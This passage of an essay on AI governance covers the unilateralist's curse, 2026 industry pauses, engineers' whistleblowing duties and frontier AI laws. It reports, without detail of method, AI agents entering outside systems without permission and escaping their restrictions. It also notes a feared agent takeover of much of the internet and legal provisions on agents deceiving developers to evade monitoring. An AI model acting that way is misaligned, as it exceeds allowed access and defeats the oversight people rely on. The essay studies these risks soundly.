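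| Groups able to launch | Chance that at least one launches | Chance that a majority thinks it safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on whoever makes the most optimistic mistake, even if no group is reckless or selfish, and adding more groups makes a large mistake more likely. They suggest that a group give weight to the others' refusal to act, and in some cases go ahead only if the groups would collectively approve.

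The same logic can work against a good project. If any group can veto a launch, the most pessimistic group decides, and adding groups makes it more likely that someone will block a safe system. If all the groups rely on the same faulty test, they will make the same mistake, so a majority vote protects them much less than the table suggests.

Yudkowsky liked that selective support let people act without first winning political power, but the curse makes this a danger, because a mistaken group can do the same. The curse also limits the value of Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, because the remaining developers would be the ones that still believed it could. People who think the work is too dangerous are also less likely to join an AI company, so even a vote among the companies' staff would probably lean towards going ahead.

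### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track the specialised chips used for AI, limit how much computing anyone could use for training, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. He said they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree to stop.

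He had mainly changed his mind about how hard the safety problem is. In 2001 he expected it to take a tenth of the effort and trusted the brightest researchers to solve it. By 2023 he thought nobody, including his own institute, was close to solving it, so helping a careful project to finish first no longer made sense. He had also come to want the kind of government control he once expected to be unworkable.

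He still believed that an unfriendly superintelligence would be a total loss and that people wouldn't get a second try. He also still thought a partial ban would hand the technology to whoever ignored it, so he wanted a worldwide ban backed by force. Lowering the computing limit over time addresses his old worry that AI would keep getting easier to build.

His objection to Joy's "we" therefore applies to his own proposal. Enforcement is more practical now than he assumed in 2001, because present training methods need large data centres, which are easier to find than a hacker in a basement. But countries would still need to agree on a ban and trust one another to keep it. They have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without abolishing them, and by his reasoning a similar partial success with AI wouldn't be enough.

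### The slowdown of 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Employees of AI companies were among those pushing the other way. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 of them, including OpenAI staff, backed an earlier call in July. Their campaign's name, "pacing the frontier", soon became the usual term for a deliberate slowdown.

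During the year, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without permission. As a result, in August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The same month, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped its restrictions.

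That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the whole field because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he wrote, because models then were too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough to be worth studying, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

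His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else.

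Altman agreed with the need to slow down and promised to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a 14 September post in which he warned that people might lose control of the future to AI and that one person or company might gain too much power. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

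President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, but on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

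The companies went further on 30 November, when Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period and the delay of its next large training run. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained that they wanted common limits on more powerful systems because even an AI with the right goals might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and asked every other leading developer to make the same commitment.

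Their statement makes the commitment depend on what counts as giving up control. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building more intelligent AI.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't give a figure. The pause didn't keep the company out of the market for long. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

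*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial. His reason is that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, since they could slow capabilities research for longer. However, smaller experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

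Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the sacrifice was small. Anthropic released new models in September and early November and went public on 19 November, so the products that currently earn it money arrived on schedule. The post adds that the share price rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but admits that this may have been because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors' reactions would be weak evidence anyway, since investors may not know how a six-week delay affects a lead.

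Most customers probably lost little. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that companies are far from using the AI they already have. It cites a survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI somewhere, but use of AI agents was below 10 per cent in almost every business function. In another study, generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours in August 2025. A few months without a better model would mostly give these companies time to catch up with the AI they have.

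Sick people might lose more from a delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. A six-week delay would lead to far fewer, and perhaps none if the extra safety work prevents an accident that would have stopped progress for longer. Any choice between halting AI for decades and pressing on has to weigh these deaths against those that a catastrophe would cause.

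### Who could check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The blog still believes that some delay happened, because Anthropic mentioned one in its October filing for investors, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The filing is evidence that the company moved a date, but it doesn't show whether the company used the time well.

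The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, and no clear line separates that from work on capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety improvement, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. An evaluator would have to see which tasks researchers gave the model and what they did with the results.

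Embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown, and in Amodei's plan they are the main way to do so. He says that Anthropic has begun working with some. With employee-like access, they could check a promised pause against records of computer use and talk to the staff involved. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. Evaluators inside one company also can't tell whether a competitor is pausing, so every company would need them before any could rely on the others to pause.

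### Whether one company must hold back alone

A company that pauses alone delays dangerous AI only until the next company gets there. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of ability in January and its nearest competitor in March. If the leader pauses for six months, dangerous AI arrives two months later. The delay is longer if the competitor depends on copying the leader, and shorter if the competitor speeds up because it now has a chance to win.

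In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this than Amodei does. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, and believes people can build AI safely. They disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, which no one has a good way to measure.

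A company still has duties even if pausing alone would have little effect. If its managers believe their next model would probably escape their control, a competitor's plan to build a similar one is a poor excuse for building it. A factory owner can't justify poisoning a river by saying the factory upstream will do it anyway. The comparison fails if building the model would make a catastrophe less likely, for example because the careful company would use it to defend everyone else. But a company that relies on this exception needs evidence for the race argument's premises, and it has a financial interest in believing them.

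A company therefore has some duties it can meet alone. It can refuse to train a model that it can't contain, use whatever lead it has to work on safety, and let outsiders check that it does both. It can't stop AI development everywhere, so its duty there is to help make an agreement possible. It could promise to pause if named competitors do the same, and accept inspectors who would confirm that all of them had stopped.

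Tech Trenches says that Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if every competitor did, and dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because some competitor would always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as any company can refuse without consequences. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI also wants shared standards, so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei concludes that only a law could bind the companies that would otherwise refuse, though an American law would still not cover Chinese companies.

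## The duties of individual engineers and their employers

Laws and agreements bind companies, but the people who train and run the models have duties of their own. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the most basic one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, he wrote, anyone who uses it "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is what people really want. One of his examples was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

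Wiener rejected the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He thought people might eventually understand what such a machine did, but perhaps long after it had finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles who can't stand up because he can't feel where his legs are.

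It follows that the less chance people have to correct a machine, the surer they must be of its purpose before they start it. An engineer can apply this by asking how long her team would take to notice a fault and how much the system could do in that time. Wiener also wanted scientists to imagine where the full use of their discoveries might lead. He accepted that any one scientist can see only a small part of this, but he called it naive to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

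### What the professional codes ask

The codes of ethics of the two main professional societies contain similar duties, though neither mentions self-improving machines. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) comes closest. Members should take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. A seed AI is almost by definition such a system. But a company can use a model to speed up its own research for months without releasing it, and the code doesn't make clear whether that counts as deployment. An engineer who takes the rule seriously should assume it does.

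ACM members must also report signs of danger, and if their leaders don't act, they may have to "blow the whistle". They should assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can do harm too. They should keep their employer's secrets unless those secrets are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code, and even then they should tell only the appropriate authorities. A company's AI safety policy is one of its own rules, so the exception covers evidence that someone has broken it.

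The code of IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is shorter. Members agree to put public safety first, to make realistic estimates from data, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. They also agree to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, but the code doesn't specify whom they should tell.

AI researchers addressed self-improvement directly at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The 22nd of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity, but it doesn't specify any measures. The principles also give designers and builders a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of their systems, and call for cooperation between teams so that they don't cut corners on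 safety.

None of these texts has much force. ACM can discipline or expel members who break its code, but engineers don't need to belong to ACM or IEEE to train an AI model, as doctors need a licence to practise. The Asilomar principles are an open letter signed by 1,200 AI and robotics researchers, and signatories who ignore them face no penalty. A California resolution introduced in 2023 recited the principles (LegiScan), but a resolution of that sort creates no duties. The codes are more useful to an engineer who objects to something, because she can show that she is applying her profession's standard and not just her own moral views.

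### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model. If it does harm, each can truthfully say she did only a small part of the work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing and discussed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors contributed to the accidents, but so did the lack of hardware safeguards, poor testing, and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the first reports.

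The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which could arise even if one person had built the whole system. He called it the responsibility gap:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't always do this.
3. Nobody can therefore fairly take the blame for some of what it does.

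Wiener's checkers programs are an early, harmless example, since they beat their programmers with tactics that nobody had written.

The first premise is too strict. People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict exactly what would go wrong. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden doesn't know whom it will bite, but he knows it might bite someone. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI wrote instructions for its agents to escape their restrictions in 2026, but after the first escape its staff knew it could happen again. Matthias's argument is stronger for the first failure of a new kind, which is the kind Yudkowsky feared most. Even then, people who skipped an easy test are responsible for not knowing what it would have shown.

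The problem of many hands is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because sharing a duty doesn't necessarily reduce each person's responsibility. If ten engineers know that someone has disconnected an alarm, and any of them could reconnect it but none does, each has failed completely. Thompson himself argued that we should judge officials individually by what they contributed.

That leaves cases in which everyone did a reasonable job and the combined result is still dangerous. A company can deal with these by deciding in advance who will answer for the decision to run the system. That person needn't understand every part of it, but must judge whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's training guidelines work this way, requiring three senior people to approve a run and any objections from staff to be recorded. This can go wrong if the company picks someone with no real power to refuse.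 The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

Lawmakers could also make companies pay for any damage their AI does, whoever is at fault. This would compensate the victims of ordinary accidents and might make companies more careful. Such a rule would help much less after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or killed the people who might have sued. The most important duties for self-improving AI are therefore the ones people have before they run the system.

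### An engineer who thinks the limit has been passed

Suppose an engineer tracks how quickly her company's training methods improve. In a normal year they become three times as efficient. The company's policy requires a pause and an outside review if AI doubles that pace. She finds that the latest threefold gain took only six months, so she believes the company has reached the limit. Her managers reply that a 1.4-fold gain came from a one-time fix to a badly written piece of code. Without that fix, efficiency would have risen 2.14-fold in six months, which is only about 1.4 times the normal pace.

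Both readings are reasonable, and she could easily be wrong. If 200 people can see the figures and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the company has reached the limit, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and a good reason to start with whatever action would do the least damage if she were mistaken. It isn't a reason to keep quiet, because if only five people understand the figures well enough to spot a real problem, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 33 per cent chance that nobody will.

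She should first raise the matter inside the company, in writing, with a prediction that would help settle it. If she is right and the pace stays the same, efficiency should rise another 1.73-fold in the next three months. If her managers are right, it should rise about 1.46-fold. Waiting three months is risky if research really is accelerating, so she should also ask for a precaution meanwhile, such as not using the newest model to develop its successor. She risks little by doing this at a well-run company, and it gives both sides a chance to find their mistakes. It may still fail, because the managers are judging a dispute they are part of and want to release the next model on time. She can then go to the head of safety or the board, at some risk to her career.

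She could also refuse to work on the project. ACM's code makes a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to accept an assignment. By refusing, she stops contributing to something she thinks is dangerous, and she may delay the work if few other people can do it. More often, a colleague takes over. As AI does more of the research, managers will increasingly be able to give the task to a model instead, so refusals will do less to slow a project. She might also lose her job, or her access to the figures. Refusal makes most sense when she objects to one particular act, such as switching off a monitor or leaving her results out of a risk report.

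If she reports the matter to a regulator, someone without a stake in the next release can examine it. But the regulator may have nobody who can tell whether the pace has doubled or risen 1.4-fold. She might also break a confidentiality agreement, and unless a law protects her, the company could dismiss or sue her. If she goes to the press, she might reveal technical details that help competitors move faster. Her case for going outside the company is much stronger if it is hiding the disagreement than if it has considered her evidence and openly reached a different conclusion. She would have good reason to go outside if the company falsely claimed in a risk report that no employee had dissented.

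An engineer who resigns no longer contributes to the work, and explaining her reasons publicly may attract attention that an internal memo can't. But she can no longer watch the figures, and the people who stay are likely to be less worried than she was. If 10 people on a team of 40 are worried and 5 of them leave, the worried share falls from 25 to 14 per cent. The engineer also gives up her salary and perhaps valuable shares.

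In this case she should probably start with the written prediction and refuse any order to hide her results. If her managers won't take precautions or let anyone independent look at the data, she should go to a regulator without waiting until she is certain. Resigning achieves less than these steps while she can still take them, unless her job requires her to keep contributing to work she thinks is dangerous. The order also depends on how fast events are moving. If the pace of research is doubling every few weeks, she may need to tell the board and a regulator on the same day.

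An engineer's employer has duties to her too. Someone outside her chain of command should check her figures and reply by a fixed date. The company shouldn't punish her for an honest mistake, because other staff would then learn to keep their doubts to themselves. It also shouldn't make departing staff promise to keep quiet about safety.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models.

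| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is bound | Developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers | Companies that sign |
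| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for those who handle the risk of serious incidents | None in the Act | Yes | A commitment not to retaliate, plus general EU law |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act |

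The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risk but doesn't mention AI that does AI research. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only counts harm that happens because the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

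A company therefore does not have to report a sudden acceleration in research as an incident. It may not even have to report that an agent broke into another company's computers, if the break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. It would have to report an agent that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and clearly made a catastrophe more likely by doing so.

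The law still affects AI-led research indirectly. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. If the framework of the company in the example included its limit on the pace of research, the company would break the law by ignoring that limit. The engineer would then need only reasonable cause to believe that this had happened, and wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was likely. But the company could change the limit, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

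She might not qualify for SB 53's protection, which covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who measures training efficiency may not have that responsibility. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protection while revising the bill. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at the annualised revenue of $65 billion that Reuters reported in August 2026.

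SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, update the whistleblower every month, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any the report accuses. An employee who claims retaliation has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Quarterly reports to directors would be far too slow in a hard takeoff, but an employee could go to the attorney general at once.

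New York's law is stricter about incidents but gives staff less help. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way, so New York also covers AI-led research only indirectly. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts. An engineer in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or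 safety.

Illinois restored both in SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws but has stronger requirements for internal whistleblower reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). An audit could help the engineer more than a fine would, since an auditor with access to the data could compare her reading of it with her managers'. But the audits don't begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

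The EU's code, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's safety and security duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its transparency and copyright duties also cover much smaller general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

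Unlike the laws in California and New York, the code explicitly mentions the automation of AI research. It lists this, along with self-improvement, among the abilities that companies should consider when they look for sources of severe risk. But the code doesn't limit the pace of research or require companies to report an acceleration. The AI Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so its reach is less clear when a company keeps a model for its own research. The Act does give engineers a wider choice of whom to tell. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the Act. They protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. They sometimes also protect people who go public, for example because the authorities failed to act.

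### Warnings and resignations

AI company staff had asked for this kind of protection before any of these laws existed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns openly, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after everything else had failed.

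SB 53 meets part of the request for an anonymous channel but doesn't protect people who go public. It also partly solves the problem of risks that aren't illegal, because a company that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law. This works only for dangers that the company chose to cover or that lawmakers required it to.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had left OpenAI earlier that year. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements after journalists reported on them. Few engineers could afford to take the risk he took, so the former employees who criticise a company that uses these agreements will mostly be rich or unusually determined.

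The resignations continued in 2026. In September, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. On 5 October, former employees of AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, according to the television station KSAT. The employees who called for a slowdown in July could stay in their jobs, and there were presumably enough of them to make it harder for a company to punish any one of them.

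Coxon's willingness to give up money is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because other people at Anthropic could see much of the same information and stayed. They also had money at stake, however. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the company's data. A warning from someone who leaves would be far more useful if an independent auditor could check it against the company's records.
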